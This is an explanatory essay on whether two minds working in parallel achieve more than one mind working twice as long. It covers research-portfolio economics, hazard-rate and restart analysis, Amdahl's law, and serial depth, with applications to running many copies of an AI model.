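# Two minds in parallel or one mind for longer: which achieves more on the same problem?

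## What exactly is being compared?

Two minds can work on a problem side by side, or one mind can work on it for twice as long. Both arrangements use the same amount of thinking. Which achieves more is an old practical question. Managers face it when staffing a project, funders when choosing between backing two laboratories and backing one for longer, and computer designers when choosing between a second processor and a faster one. Psychologists, economists and philosophers of science have each studied parts of it.

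Mind-hours are the number of minds multiplied by the hours each one works. Two people who work 100 hours each put in 200 mind-hours, and so does one person who works 200 hours. Calendar time is the time that passes while the work is done, however many minds are doing it. Serial thinking is a single line of work in which later steps build on earlier ones. Parallel thinking is several lines of work on the same problem at once.

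The classic warning against treating mind-hours as a measure of progress comes from software engineering. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks (1975) pointed out that a project's cost varies with the number of workers times the number of months, but its progress does not. Workers and months are interchangeable only when the workers can split the task and don't need to communicate, as in reaping wheat. His example of the other extreme is bearing a child, which takes nine months no matter how many women are assigned to it.

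Nobody can copy a human mind or double its speed, but AI loosens both limits. A developer can start a second copy of a model, with the same knowledge, habits and goals as the first at the outset, or let one copy think for longer. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimated how many copies one company could run. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and a model produces roughly half a million on work that would take a human researcher one day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million with a tenfold margin either way. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as today's systems do. It also counts researchers rather than measuring what they would achieve, and Chan and colleagues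 note that extra researchers may duplicate each other's efforts and that some problems have to be solved in sequence.

### Three comparisons

People who ask whether two minds are better than one may mean any of three comparisons, and an answer that is right for one can be wrong for the others.

Both sides get the same number of mind-hours, so two minds working for one year are compared with one mind working for two years. If they achieve the same amount, the pair still finishes a year earlier, which would make it the better choice for anyone in a hurry. The comparison covers only how much each side achieves, not how soon.

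With equal calendar time, two minds work for a year and one mind works for the same year at double speed. The amount of thinking is again equal, if each hour at double speed counts as two mind-hours, and now the deadline is equal too. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about machine intelligence, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person sped up tenfold would find it in a tenth of the time. Ten ordinary people searching at once would find it only a bit sooner than one would, unless they found a clever way to complement each other.

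For pure thought, a year at double speed equals two years at normal speed. They differ when the thinker has to wait for something to happen in the world. Chan and colleagues mention that training a large AI model can take three months or more. If each run takes three months, a researcher with two years can do eight runs in sequence and learn from each before planning the next. A researcher at double speed with one year can do four, and spends much of that year waiting. Two researchers with one year also get four rounds, but with enough equipment they can try two things in each.

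The remaining comparison is between two minds working for a year and one mind working for a year. The pair has twice the thinking time, so it should achieve more unless the newcomer gets in the way, which does happen. In an example from Brooks, a manager tries to rescue a late project by adding two people to a team of three. The two newcomers and the colleague who trains them each lose a month, so three months of labour go to unplanned work, and the project finishes just as late as before.

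*The Task Space*, a 2026 experiment, had 1,231 people do a selection of 20 tasks alone, in threes or in sixes. It compared each group with a "nominal group", the same number of people who had done the task separately and were combined only on paper. The groups that talked did better than a randomly chosen member of the nominal group in 19 of the 20 tasks, but better than its best member in only five. Depending on the task and its difficulty, group results ranged from three times worse than the best individual's to 60% better. These figures measure what interaction adds when the number of people stays fixed. Nobody worked alone for three or six times as long, so the experiment doesn't show how one person would have done with the whole group's time.

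### Four ways of achieving more

"Achieving more" can mean at least four things, and each requires a different way of combining two minds' output. The psychologist Ivan Steiner classified group tasks partly by how members' work is combined. *Task performance*, a set of university teaching notes, lists his categories: a group's result may be the sum of its members' work, the average, the best member's work, the worst member's work, or whatever mixture the group decides on.

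Suppose a problem has to be solved only once, such as finding the code to a lock with 10,000 possible codes. One person trying them in turn needs about 5,000 tries on average. Two people who take half the codes each need about 2,500 tries apiece, which is the same number of mind-hours in half the calendar time. They can work separately because the lock opens when either of them finds the right code. Many problems have no such check. In Steiner's category for these problems, a group matches its best member only if it can tell who that is. *The Task Space* classifies tasks partly by whether, when someone who can solve the problem explains the answer, the others would accept it without contest. If they wouldn't, a second mind may find the right answer but fail to convince the other. Even with a perfect check, whether two separate attempts beat one long attempt depends on how the chance of success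 grows with time.

If the problem is to estimate a quantity, the two answers should be averaged instead. Suppose a tower is 100 metres high and two people guess 110 and 94. The average is 102, closer than either guess. If they guess 110 and 106, the average is 108, which is worse than the second guess alone. Averaging cancels errors to the extent that some guesses are too high and others too low. The correlation between two minds, meaning the degree to which they succeed, fail or err together, therefore matters here as it does in the other three cases.

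When the aim is to find the best of many options, someone has to choose. If two architects submit designs worth 7 and 9 to a client who can build only one, the client gets at most 9, not 16. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) describe parallel research this way in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*. If two teams produce results of quality x₁ and x₂, society's payoff before costs is max{x₁, x₂}, the larger of the two. The second team therefore adds less when the teams tend to succeed and fail together. Suppose each architect is equally likely to produce a 5 or a 9. If their results are independent, at least one produces a 9 three times out of four, and the client can expect 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 5 = 8. If they always succeed and fail together, the client can expect 7, the same as from one architect. Choosing the better design is also harder than checking whether a lock has opened, because the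 client has to judge quality and may pick the worse one.

When each result builds on earlier ones, people working in parallel have to merge their work. Two people writing a ten-chapter textbook can take five chapters each, but they have to agree on notation, and whoever writes chapter six may need a theorem that chapter three does not yet contain. Trammell (2026) writes in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that extra research effort speeds up progress only to the extent that researchers can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and recombine the results. He gives the example of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. However many engineers join the team, they will not manage it in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

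Merging people's work also takes effort, which grows with the number of people. Brooks calculated that if every part of a job must be separately coordinated with every other part, n workers have n(n − 1)/2 pairs to coordinate, which is one pair for two workers, three for three, and six for four. Two minds therefore need the least coordination of any group. Economists use growth models of research to try to estimate how much merging and coordination reduce output when the workforce is very large.

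### Why a repeated idea adds nothing

Bread is what economists call a rival good. Whoever eats a loaf leaves less for everybody else, so two loaves feed twice as many people as one. An idea is nonrival, which means that any number of people can use it without using it up. Once bakers have a recipe, a second identical recipe is worth nothing to them. As Trammell points out, a society that doubles everything it puts into baking can at least do the same thing twice and get twice the bread. But if it doubles everything it puts into research and the two teams do the same work, the second team only duplicates the first team's paper.

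Dasgupta and Maskin say that a discovery made a second, third or fourth time adds no value, but they exempt independent confirmations in a footnote. 4gravitons' *Lack of Recognition Is a Symptom, Not a Cause* (2024), a post on a physics blog, makes nearly the same exception, arguing that repeating a discovery can at best improve the statistical evidence, and that a theorem or a concept does not gain even that. This is a little too strict, since a second proof by another route can teach mathematicians something. Dasgupta and Maskin also grant that rival discoverers rarely find exactly the same thing, but most of the benefit still comes from one version.

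A second mind working on the same problem may also bring a discovery sooner, even when it contributes no idea that the other would have missed. Carl Wilhelm Scheele discovered oxygen in 1772, and Joseph Priestley discovered it independently in 1774. *Distinguishing the impact and value of an idea* uses the case to separate the impact of the discovery, which was huge, from the value of Scheele's having made it, which was fairly low because Priestley would have discovered oxygen anyway. On those dates, Scheele brought the discovery forward by at most two years.

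Duplication is work that yields only what another mind has found or is about to find. The blog post attributes rediscovery to failures to communicate, either because news of the first result had not had time to travel or because it never reached the right community. Two minds in constant contact would avoid that, but they could still spend months on the same half-finished argument before either had anything to report. They could also both try the same approach and fail. Historians of science rarely record simultaneous failures, so, as Dasgupta and Maskin point out, the known cases of simultaneous discovery understate how much effort researchers duplicate.

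### Same goal, different route

None of this follows from a shared goal alone. In the lock example, both searchers want the lock open, and they waste nothing when they split the codes between them. If each instead starts at 0000 and counts upward at the same pace, the second searcher is useless, because the two now share a method as well as a goal.

Suppose two searchers each try a lock's 10,000 possible codes in their own random order, without consulting each other. On average, they will open it after about 3,300 tries apiece. That is quicker than one searcher's 5,000, but it takes about 6,700 tries between them, so the pair uses more mind-hours than one person working steadily. If both happen to use the same shuffled list, the pair is no faster than one searcher, because they share the same random choices as well as the same goal and method. Knowledge also matters, since a searcher who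 knows the owner's birthday will start with different codes. If the code contains a letter and neither searcher thinks of trying letters, they have a shared blind spot, and adding a hundred more searchers like them will not help.

In Dasgupta and Maskin's model, two teams pursue the same target, and each picks a project from a line running from 0 to 1. The closer together their picks are, the more strongly their results correlate. Diversity here means a similar distance between thinkers, whose different knowledge, methods or biases lead them to different ideas and errors. Copies of an AI model start with very little diversity. Trammell says that even if every copy were as clever as Einstein, their biases would be highly correlated. He thinks Einstein and Niels Bohr together may well have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred Einsteins could have. He expects that developers will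 eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, because they can alter an artificial network far more freely than anyone can alter a brain.

### The pull in each direction

The intuitive case for a second mind is that it brings a fresh view, because it has not spent six months getting attached to the wrong approach. It is also insurance. Dasgupta and Maskin hold that, since nobody knows in advance which project will succeed, society generally does well to keep several going and tolerate some duplicated success. They add that basic research sometimes has only one right way forward, and nobody can tell beforehand which it is. In that case, two teams on different paths fail for different reasons.

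A single mind that works for longer builds on what it has learned. It needs no meetings or training from a colleague, and it can keep in mind the parts of the problem that a pair would have to explain to each other. *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work* discusses AI safety researcher Nate Soares's description of problems that seem to need one researcher to retreat "to a mountain lair for a handful of years". His examples are Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry.

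*Superintelligence 5* gives a more general argument for the single mind. A group can only do work that can be split into parallel parts, it has more communication overhead, and it cannot finish any single item as quickly as a mind of matching speed. So a fast enough mind should be able to do anything the group can. The notes also give a counterexample: groups often contain people with different knowledge and approaches, and may think more productively for that reason. But a single fast mind could also vary its approach, trying one in the morning and another in the afternoon. The strength of that reply depends on whether a mind can think differently about a problem after spending a morning on it.

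## When do two separate attempts beat one attempt of twice the length?

The comparison is simplest for problems like the combination lock. Either two minds each work on the problem for T weeks without talking to each other, or one mind works on it for 2T weeks. The arrangement more likely to produce a solution achieves more.

Let S(t) be the chance that a mind starting from scratch still hasn't solved the problem after t weeks. If two minds each work for T weeks and their results are independent, both fail with probability S(T)². One mind working for 2T weeks fails with probability S(2T). The pair is therefore more likely to solve the problem when S(T)² is less than S(2T).

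Dividing both sides of the rule by S(T) leaves S(T) on one side and S(2T)/S(T) on the other. S(T) is the chance that a fresh mind fails in T weeks, and S(2T)/S(T) is the chance that a mind which has already failed for T weeks fails for T more. Two separate attempts are therefore better when a fresh mind is more likely to solve the problem in the next T weeks than one that has just spent T weeks on it without success.

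Whether two separate attempts beat one of twice the length depends on the hazard rate, the chance of solving the problem in the next moment, given that it is still unsolved. If the hazard rate adds up to H(t) from the start to time t, the chance that one mind has not solved the problem by then is S(t) = e^(−H(t)). Two minds working for T weeks each accumulate 2H(T), while one mind working for 2T weeks accumulates H(2T). Both totals include one pass through weeks 0 to T, so the comparison is between the hazard in a second pass through those weeks and the hazard in weeks T to 2T. The pair wins if the rate falls throughout, the single mind wins if it rises throughout, and they tie if it is constant.

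### Three problems, ten weeks each

Let T be ten weeks, and suppose the hazard rate stays at 1/10 a week, as it would for someone who tries random codes on a lock without keeping a record. After ten weeks of failure, the chance of success in the next ten is the same as it was at the start. The chance of failing for ten weeks is e^(−1), or 37%. Two minds both fail in ten weeks with probability e^(−2), as does one mind in 20 weeks, so the chance of success is 86% either way.

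Now suppose a mind has to spend four weeks learning the subject before it has any chance of success, and that the rate is 1/10 a week from then on. Each member of the pair gets six useful weeks, 12 in all, so their chance of success is 1 − e^(−1.2), or 70%. The single mind only has to learn the subject once and gets 16 useful weeks, so its chance is 1 − e^(−1.6), or 80%.

In a third problem there is nothing to learn, but half of all attempts start on a dead end and can never succeed. The other half have a hazard rate of 1/5 per week. One mind working for ten weeks fails with probability 0.5 + 0.5e^(−2), or 57%. Both members of a pair therefore fail 32% of the time, so the pair succeeds 68% of the time. A single mind working for 20 weeks succeeds 49% of the time, and working longer can't raise that above 50%.

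| Problem | Newcomer succeeds in 10 weeks | Mind that has failed for 10 weeks succeeds in 10 more | Two minds, 10 weeks each | One mind, 20 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 63% | 63% | 86% | 86% |
| Four weeks of learning | 45% | 63% | 70% | 80% |
| Possible dead end | 43% | 10% | 68% | 49% |

In the dead-end problem, nobody gets tired or stale, so a mind on a good path is as likely to succeed in its fifteenth week as in its first. But ten weeks of failure raise the probability that the path is a dead end from 50% to 88%, so the average hazard rate falls from 10% a week to about 2.4%.

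The pair's 68% also depends on each mind having an independent 50% chance of hitting a dead end. Copies that share the same dead end would do no better than the single mind. Two minds also have no advantage if there is a 50% chance that nobody can solve the problem, and otherwise the rate is 1/5 for everyone. The pair's chance of success is then 49%, the same as the single mind's. So a funder who notices that projects rarely succeed after their second year can't conclude that fresh teams would do better, because the remaining projects may just be the hard ones.

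### New better than used

Reliability engineers have names for these patterns. A part is "new better than used" if a new one is more likely to last any given further time than a used one that still works. Tyres are an example, because they wear down. A part is "new worse than used" if the used one is more likely to last, as when the faulty parts in a batch burn out in the first few days and any survivor is probably sound. New better than used means that S(x + y) ≤ S(x)S(y) for all x and y, and new worse than used reverses the inequality. A constant hazard rate makes the two sides equal. Hollander and Proschan (1972), in *Testing Whether New is Better than Used*, devised a statistical test to tell parts that are new better than used from parts whose age makes no difference.

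The names are confusing here because the "lifetime" is how long the problem stays unsolved, so a long one is bad for whoever is working on it. If the problem is "new better than used", earlier work makes it easier to solve, and the mind that has already put in T weeks should carry on. If it is "new worse than used", T weeks of failure are a sign that the same mind will keep failing, and a fresh attempt is more likely to succeed. Setting x and y both equal to T gives the comparison between S(2T) and S(T)².

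Computer scientists face the same choice when they can send a job to several unreliable machines and keep whichever answer arrives first. Kim, Righter and Wolff (2009), in *Job Replication on Multiserver Systems*, studied this choice for networks of borrowed computers such as SETI@home. With ten machines, an operator can run ten jobs at once, five jobs with two copies each, or two jobs with five copies each. A second copy takes a machine away from another job, so it is worthwhile only if it at least doubles the speed. Kim and colleagues proved that running every job on all the machines gives the most capacity when running times are new worse than used, and that making no copies gives the most when they are new better than used. With a constant hazard rate, the number of copies doesn't affect capacity. For two machines, a sufficient condition for copying to be worthwhile is that S(2x) ≥ S(x)²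 for every x, which is the same rule that applies to two minds.

Kim and colleagues also estimated how long 100 machines would take to finish 100 jobs. When the standard deviation of running times was a tenth of the mean, running one copy of each job took 1.3 units of time, and running 100 copies of each, one job after another, took 78. When the standard deviation was 11 times the mean, one copy of each took 477 units and 100 copies took 0.6. When it was 1.3 times the mean, five copies were best. These figures make copying look slightly better than it is, because one slow job holds up the whole batch. They also assume that delays come from the machine and not from the job, which makes the copies independent. Two minds working on the same hard problem may not be independent in this way.

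Some problems belong to neither class. If solving times are log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, the hazard rate first rises and then falls, so the better choice can switch from one mind to two as the total working time grows. Suppose half of all attempts would succeed within ten weeks, and the natural logarithm of the time has a standard deviation of 1. With five mind-weeks in total, the pair has a 16% chance of success and the single mind 24%. With 20 mind-weeks they are almost level, at 75% and 76%. With 40, the pair is ahead by 94% to 92%.

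### Up to 256 attempts at once

Computer programs are useful for testing the theory because anyone can run the same program hundreds of times from scratch. A Las Vegas algorithm is a program that makes random choices, returns only correct answers, and takes a different amount of time on each run. In *Prediction of Parallel Speed-ups for Las Vegas Algorithms*, Truchet, Richoux and Codognet (2012) worked out how much faster n independent runs find an answer than one run, if all stop as soon as one succeeds. The speed-up is the average time of a single run divided by the average time of the quickest of n runs.

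Suppose every run has a fixed start-up time x₀, during which it can't succeed, and then a constant hazard rate λ. One run takes x₀ + 1/λ on average. With n runs, the chance that one of them succeeds in the next moment is n times as large, so the search takes only 1/(nλ), but every run still has to get through its own start-up. The speed-up is

G(n) = (x₀ + 1/λ) / (x₀ + 1/(nλ)).

With no start-up time, the speed-up equals n. Otherwise it cannot exceed 1 + 1/(λx₀), however many runs there are. In the problem with four weeks of learning, one mind needs 14 weeks on average and two need nine, a speed-up of 1.56. Two minds use 18 mind-weeks in total, compared with 14 for one. A hundred minds would still need just over four weeks on average.

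Truchet and colleagues tested this on three puzzles. One was to order 700 notes so that every interval between neighbours is different. Another was to fill a 200-by-200 magic square. The third, the Costas array, was to place 21 marks on a grid, one in each row and column, so that no two pairs of marks are the same distance apart in the same direction. They ran a search program about 650 to 720 times on each puzzle, fitted a curve to the running times, and used the curve to predict the speed-up on up to 256 processor cores.

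| Puzzle | Curve that fitted single runs | 64 cores: predicted | 64 cores: measured | 256 cores: predicted | 256 cores: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 notes | Start-up time, then constant rate | 37.8 | 29.3 | 67.2 | 48.0 |
| Magic square | Log-normal with a start-up time | 28.3 | 29.9 | 39.7 | 45.0 |
| Costas array | Constant rate | 64.0 | 60.0 | 256.0 | 290.5 |

The predictions correctly identify the Costas array as the one puzzle on which speed-up keeps pace with the number of cores. They are less accurate on the 700 notes, where the measured speed-up is 22% below the prediction at 64 cores and 29% below it at 256. On the Costas array, the measured speed-up with 256 cores is more than 256, which is better than the tie that a constant rate implies. The excess may be luck, because the result is an average of 50 runs whose times vary enormously, with a standard error of about 14%.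 According to *Using Sequential Runtime Distributions for the Parallel Speedup Prediction* (2024), researchers have believed since the mid-1990s that searches of this kind can speed up in proportion to the number of runs. For the 700 notes and the magic square, 256 cores use more than five times as much computing as one core.

A result for 256 runs may not apply to two. On the log-normal curve that Truchet and colleagues fitted to the magic square, two parallel runs would reach a solution about 2.8 times as fast as one, so they would use less computing in total. This is because a few runs take extremely long, and when one does, a second run usually finishes first. Beyond about 50 runs, adding more mostly wastes computing.

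### Can one mind imitate two?

A single run could get much of the 2.8-fold speed-up from two runs by starting afresh partway through. One mind with 2T weeks can work for T weeks and, if it has failed, set its notes aside and start again. It then fails both times with probability S(T)², the same as the pair. So for the same total mind-hours, two minds can beat one only if the single mind is unwilling or unable to set its first attempt aside, or if it could never have made the second attempt because the two minds differ.

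Computer scientists call the general form of this argument Brent's principle. One processor can do the work of p processors by taking their steps in turn. A parallel program without random choices therefore can't run more than p times as fast as the best serial program, because a single processor could then imitate it and beat that serial program. *A Parallel Space Saving Algorithm For Frequent Items* (2014) mentions two apparent exceptions. First, several machines may have enough memory for a task that one machine can't hold, and two people may likewise keep more details in their heads than one. Second, if two processors search separate halves of a space, one may find the answer almost immediately, when a serial program would have had to finish the other half first. That is luck, and it averages out if the answer is equally likely to be anywhere.

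Programmers routinely restart randomised programs. Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman published the central results in 1993, and Scaman (2023) restates them in *Black-box Acceleration of Las Vegas Algorithms and Algorithmic Reverse Jensen's Inequalities*. If the programmer knows how running times vary, the best plan is to restart after the same fixed time until a run succeeds. The average total time is then the average length of an attempt divided by the chance that an attempt succeeds. For some problems the best cut-off is infinite, so the program should never restart. If the programmer knows nothing about the running times, a schedule of many short attempts and a few longer ones, with lengths 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4 and so on, takes longer than the best plan by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the best plan's time. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* applies these schedules to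 AI agents, which can also get stuck, and *Faster Motion Planning via Restarts* (2025) uses restarts to help robots find a path sooner.

A single mind that works on the dead-end problem for 20 weeks without starting over has a 49% chance of solving it. Starting over after ten weeks raises its chance to 68%, the same as the pair's. Starting over every five weeks raises it to 78%, and every week to 85%. The pair can also start over, but this gives it no advantage over a single mind that does so equally often. For example, two minds that start over every five weeks also have a 78% chance, because they make the same four attempts between them.

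Lorenz (2016) proved in *Completion Probabilities and Parallel Restart Strategies under an Imposed Deadline* that n processors are exactly as likely to succeed by a deadline as one processor with n times as long, if they all restart after the same time and the deadline is a whole multiple of that time. He also cites a theorem by Shylo and colleagues that n processors are never more than n times as fast as one when the group and the single processor each use the restart time that suits them best.

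Scaman shows that a single machine can share its time among several restart schedules by picking one at random at each step. A schedule that gets half the machine's time takes, on average, at most twice as long as it would with the whole machine. So a mind that can't decide when to give up on its first idea can divide its time between that idea and a new one, and on average it will take at most twice as long as the better plan would have taken alone.

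Restarting does harm if the hazard rate is rising. Lorenz (2017), in *Runtime Distributions and Criteria for Restarts*, shows that it helps if the median running time is less than half the mean. If a programmer restarts every run at the median, half of the attempts succeed, so a solution takes two attempts on average, and the average total time is at most twice the median. The magic square meets this condition, with a median of 164,000 steps and a mean of 444,000, so restarting at the median would bring the average down to 328,000 steps or fewer. For the 700 notes and the Costas array, the median is between 65% and 70% of the mean, which is about what a constant hazard rate would give. Restarts can still help when the condition isn't met, but often not by much. Lorenz found that they always help with log-normal times, although the gain is marginal unless the times are widely spread.

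There is some reason to expect wide spreads. A log-normal distribution arises when many independent factors multiply together, just as a bell curve arises when they add up. *Evidence for Long-Tails in SLS Algorithms* (2021) examined local-search programs on logical formulas to which redundant conditions had been added. One program's running times departed detectably from a log-normal distribution on only five of 230 formulas, no more than chance would produce. The paper's explanation is that each added condition multiplies the difficulty by a small factor. The paper also proves that, under mild mathematical conditions, restarts help whenever the hazard rate eventually falls towards zero.

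Unlike a program that restarts from scratch, a person who starts over can keep what is still useful. Suppose a problem takes four weeks to learn, each path has an even chance of being a dead end, and a good path leads to a solution at a rate of 1/5 per week. Two minds with ten weeks each have a 58% chance of solving it. One mind that stays on its first path for all 20 weeks has a 48% chance. If it instead switches to a new path after four weeks of learning and eight weeks on the first path, its chance is 64%. This is higher than the pair's chance because one mind can make both attempts after learning the subject only once.

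### What delay costs

The single mind needs more calendar time, and waiting can be expensive. Take the earlier problem with four weeks of learning and no dead ends, where work continues until the problem is solved. Two minds finish five weeks sooner than one on average, but they use 18 mind-weeks instead of 14. Two minds are therefore cheaper if a week's delay costs more than 80% of a mind-week. If it costs ten times as much as a mind-week, a team of five is cheapest.

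Nelson (1959) analysed this trade-off for US Air Force weapons development in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, a study for the research organisation RAND. He concluded that parallel projects are most worthwhile when the Air Force wants a large technical advance, nobody knows which design will turn out best, and prototypes cost little compared with the whole system.

Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, retells an example from Nelson's later work in which an air force wants a new fighter. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months, and shows whether the design is good or poor. Finishing a good design takes another $50 million and 20 months, and finishing a poor one takes another $100 million and 50 months. Each design has a 40% chance of being good. With one prototype, the expected cost is $90 million and the expected time is 58 months. With two prototypes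 at once, the chance that at least one is good rises to 64%, and the expected figures fall to $88 million and 50.8 months, including the cost of the second prototype. If each month of delay costs another $1 million, building three prototypes at once has the lowest expected cost.

Scherer objects that Nelson left out the option of trying designs one after another. The air force could build one prototype and build another only if the first design is poor, up to a limit of three. A single mind that starts afresh after a poor attempt works the same way. This plan costs $80.4 million on average and takes 65.7 months, which makes it cheaper but slower than the parallel plans. Compared with building two prototypes at once, it saves $7.6 million but takes about 15 months longer, so it is better only if a month's delay costs less than about half a million dollars.

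Scherer points out that a fixed price per month of delay is a simplification. A finished project usually brings a stream of benefits, and a delay loses the benefits that would have arrived in the meantime. The more valuable those benefits are, the more approaches are worth running at once. The American atomic bomb project is an extreme case. US authorities began by backing five ways of producing the material for a bomb, each at an expected cost of about $100 million, and took four of them into production. In December 1941 gas centrifuges were one of the two most promising methods, but they proved unworkable at the time and the authorities cancelled the plant within a year.

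A planner can also mix the two approaches by running several trials at once and then, if they all fail, several more. Scherer calculated the best plans for a project in which each trial costs $1,000 and has a 1% chance of success, and a success brings in $25,000 a year until year 25. If all the trials have to run in the first year, it's best to run 108, which gives a 66% chance of success. With two yearly rounds, the best plan allows for up to 174 trials. The chance of success rises to 83% and the average time to 1.42 years, and profit increases substantially. With four rounds, the figures are 264 trials, 93% and 1.92 years, but the third and fourth rounds add little profit. The calculation assumes that nobody learns from failed trials. Scherer had earlier found that such learning strengthens the case for working in sequence, while ideas passing between simultaneous trials strengthen the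 case for working in parallel.

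## Which problems need a single line of thought?

Two minds can also divide one problem between them. How much time this saves depends on which parts have to wait for others. Suppose a mathematician plans to prove a theorem using three lemmas, smaller results that the main proof relies on.

| Part | Days of work | Has to wait for |
|---|---|---|
| Lemma A | 3 | Nothing |
| Lemma B | 3 | Nothing |
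| Lemma C | 2 | Lemma A |
| Theorem | 4 | Lemmas B and C |

One mathematician needs 12 days for all of it. Lemma A, Lemma C and the theorem form a nine-day chain, because each depends on the one before. Serial depth is the length of the longest such chain, which here is nine days.

With two mathematicians, one proves Lemmas A and C while the other proves Lemma B. One of them starts on the theorem after five days and proves it by the end of day nine. They spend six of their combined 18 mind-days waiting. A third mathematician would save no time. A single mathematician who thinks twice as fast would finish in six days, because the extra speed shortens every step, including those that must be done in order.

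### Total work and the longest chain

Let W be the total work, D the serial depth and N the number of workers. The finishing time can't be less than D, because the steps of the longest chain have to follow one another. It also can't be less than W/N, because N workers do at most N days of work in a day. For the two mathematicians these limits are nine days and six days, so the longest chain limits how soon they can finish.

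The finishing time also has an upper limit, as long as nobody sits idle while a part is ready to start. If someone is idle, the others must be working on every part that is ready, so the longest remaining chain is getting shorter. This can happen on at most D days, and everyone is busy on all the others. The finishing time is therefore at most D + (W − D)/N.

Suppose a project contains 1,000 days of work and has a serial depth of 10 days. Two workers will finish it in 500 to 505 days, so the second worker nearly halves the time. A hundred workers will need between 10 and 20 days. A long chain can therefore seriously limit a hundred minds but hardly matter for two. Two minds are certain to waste time only if the chain makes up more than half of the work.

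With equal mind-hours, though, the pair can at best match one mind that has the same knowledge and skills, because that mind can do both workers' parts in turn. If either worker ever has to wait, the single mind gets more done.

Serial depth also depends on the method. Someone who adds up 1,024 numbers by keeping a running total does 1,023 additions, each of which needs the previous result. But 512 people could each add one pair of numbers, then 256 people could each add a pair of the results, and so on. This still takes 1,023 additions, but only ten rounds. A researcher may think that a problem needs one long line of thought only because they solved it that way.

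But the mathematicians' table applies only if they know from the start which lemmas they need. In research, people often find out what to prove next only by proving something else. If the mathematicians could identify each lemma only after finishing the previous one, they would have to do all four parts in sequence, which would take 12 days, and a second mathematician would save no time.

### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

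In the 1960s the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out how much a small indivisible share of a job limits a parallel computer. His law sorts the work into two kinds. Workers can divide a share f evenly among any number of people, and only one person at a time can do the rest. If one worker takes one unit of time, N workers take (1 − f) + f/N. The speed-up is the old time divided by the new one:

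S(N) = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/N).

As N grows, f/N shrinks towards zero, so the speed-up can never exceed 1/(1 − f).

If a job takes one worker 100 hours and 80% of it can be divided, two workers need 20 hours for the indivisible part and 40 for the rest, a total of 60 hours and a speed-up of 1.67. Ten workers need 28 hours, a speed-up of 3.6. A hundred need 20.8 hours, and no number of workers can do the job more than five times as fast as one. Even a job that is 99% divisible can be sped up at most 100 times. *Amdahl, Gustafson, coding agents, and you*, a post on the software blog Surfing Complexity, illustrates this with a job that takes one machine 100 hours and would still take an infinitely large supercomputer one hour.

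Amdahl's law can also be used to compare equal mind-hours. If two people get 50 hours each for the job that is 80% divisible, one of them waits for the first 20 hours while the other does the indivisible part. They then have 30 hours each for the divisible part, so they do 60 of its 80 hours. One person with 100 hours finishes the whole job, and so does one person who works at double speed for 50 hours.

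The computer scientist John Gustafson objected that people usually buy a bigger computer to solve a bigger problem, not to solve the same one faster, and bigger problems tend to have a larger divisible share. Suppose the indivisible part stays at 20 hours while the rest of the job grows. In 100 hours, two workers can finish the indivisible part and then do 160 hours of divisible work. One worker would need 180 hours for all of that, so the speed-up is 1.8 instead of 1.67. With 100 workers it's about 80, compared with 4.8 on the original job.

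Gustafson's reply helps only if the larger problem is the one somebody wants solved. The blog post's example is a climate model that divides the atmosphere into a grid and gives each processor a piece. With twice as many processors, forecasters can cover twice the area in the same time, but they still can't calculate Thursday's weather before they know Wednesday's. Similarly, two mathematicians with two unrelated theorems to prove can take one each and work without waiting for each other, but this doesn't make either proof much quicker if the proof is one long chain of steps.

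*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies Amdahl's law to people who direct AI agents. The part that can't be divided is the share of decisions that the agents can't predict and a person has to make. In a simulation of a task with 5,000 decisions, 30% of them new to the agents, the person put in 0.84 units of effort per decision. With more accurate agents that corrected most of their own mistakes, this fell to 0.36. In both cases, doubling the size of the task roughly doubled the human effort.

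As Liang acknowledges, this proportional growth mostly follows from the model's assumptions, and it would stop if agents learned enough during a task to need fewer and fewer instructions. The comparison with Amdahl's law is also looser than it seems, because the model treats the decisions as roughly independent. The task would still need a lot of human judgement, but several people could share the decisions, which wouldn't have to be made one after another.

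### Can a better method always shorten the chain?

Adding up a list may once have seemed bound to be slow, but it can be sped up by adding parts of the list at the same time. Most computer scientists believe that some other long chains of steps can't be shortened much by dividing the work.

The class P contains the problems that one computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. Some of these problems can be solved much faster with many processors. A problem is in the class NC if the number of steps in sequence grows no faster than a fixed power of the logarithm of n, using a number of processors that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. For a list of a million items, the logarithm to base 2 is about 20, so this could mean 20 steps in sequence, or 400 if the logarithm is squared, instead of a million. Adding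 up a list is in NC. A problem in P but outside NC is "inherently serial".

The P-complete problems are the best candidates for inherently serial problems in P. Every problem in P can be translated quickly into any of them, so a fast parallel method for one P-complete problem would give a fast parallel method for every problem in P. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists, but nobody has proved that it doesn't.

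The standard example is the circuit value problem, which is to find the final output of a circuit of logic gates, given its wiring and starting values. Each gate takes one or two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs a 0 or 1. An AND gate, for instance, outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. The obvious method is to work through the gates in order, which is easy but slow if the circuit has many layers.

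Suppose it has 1,000 layers. A second worker starting at layer 501 doesn't know what layer 500 will output. If only a single 0 or 1 passes from one half to the other, two extra workers can start the second half early, one assuming a 0 and the other assuming a 1. When the first half is finished, the wrong answer is discarded. That halves the time. But if 20 such values pass between the halves, covering every combination would take more than a million extra workers. In general, the number of extra workers needed to guess ahead grows exponentially with the number of values passed.

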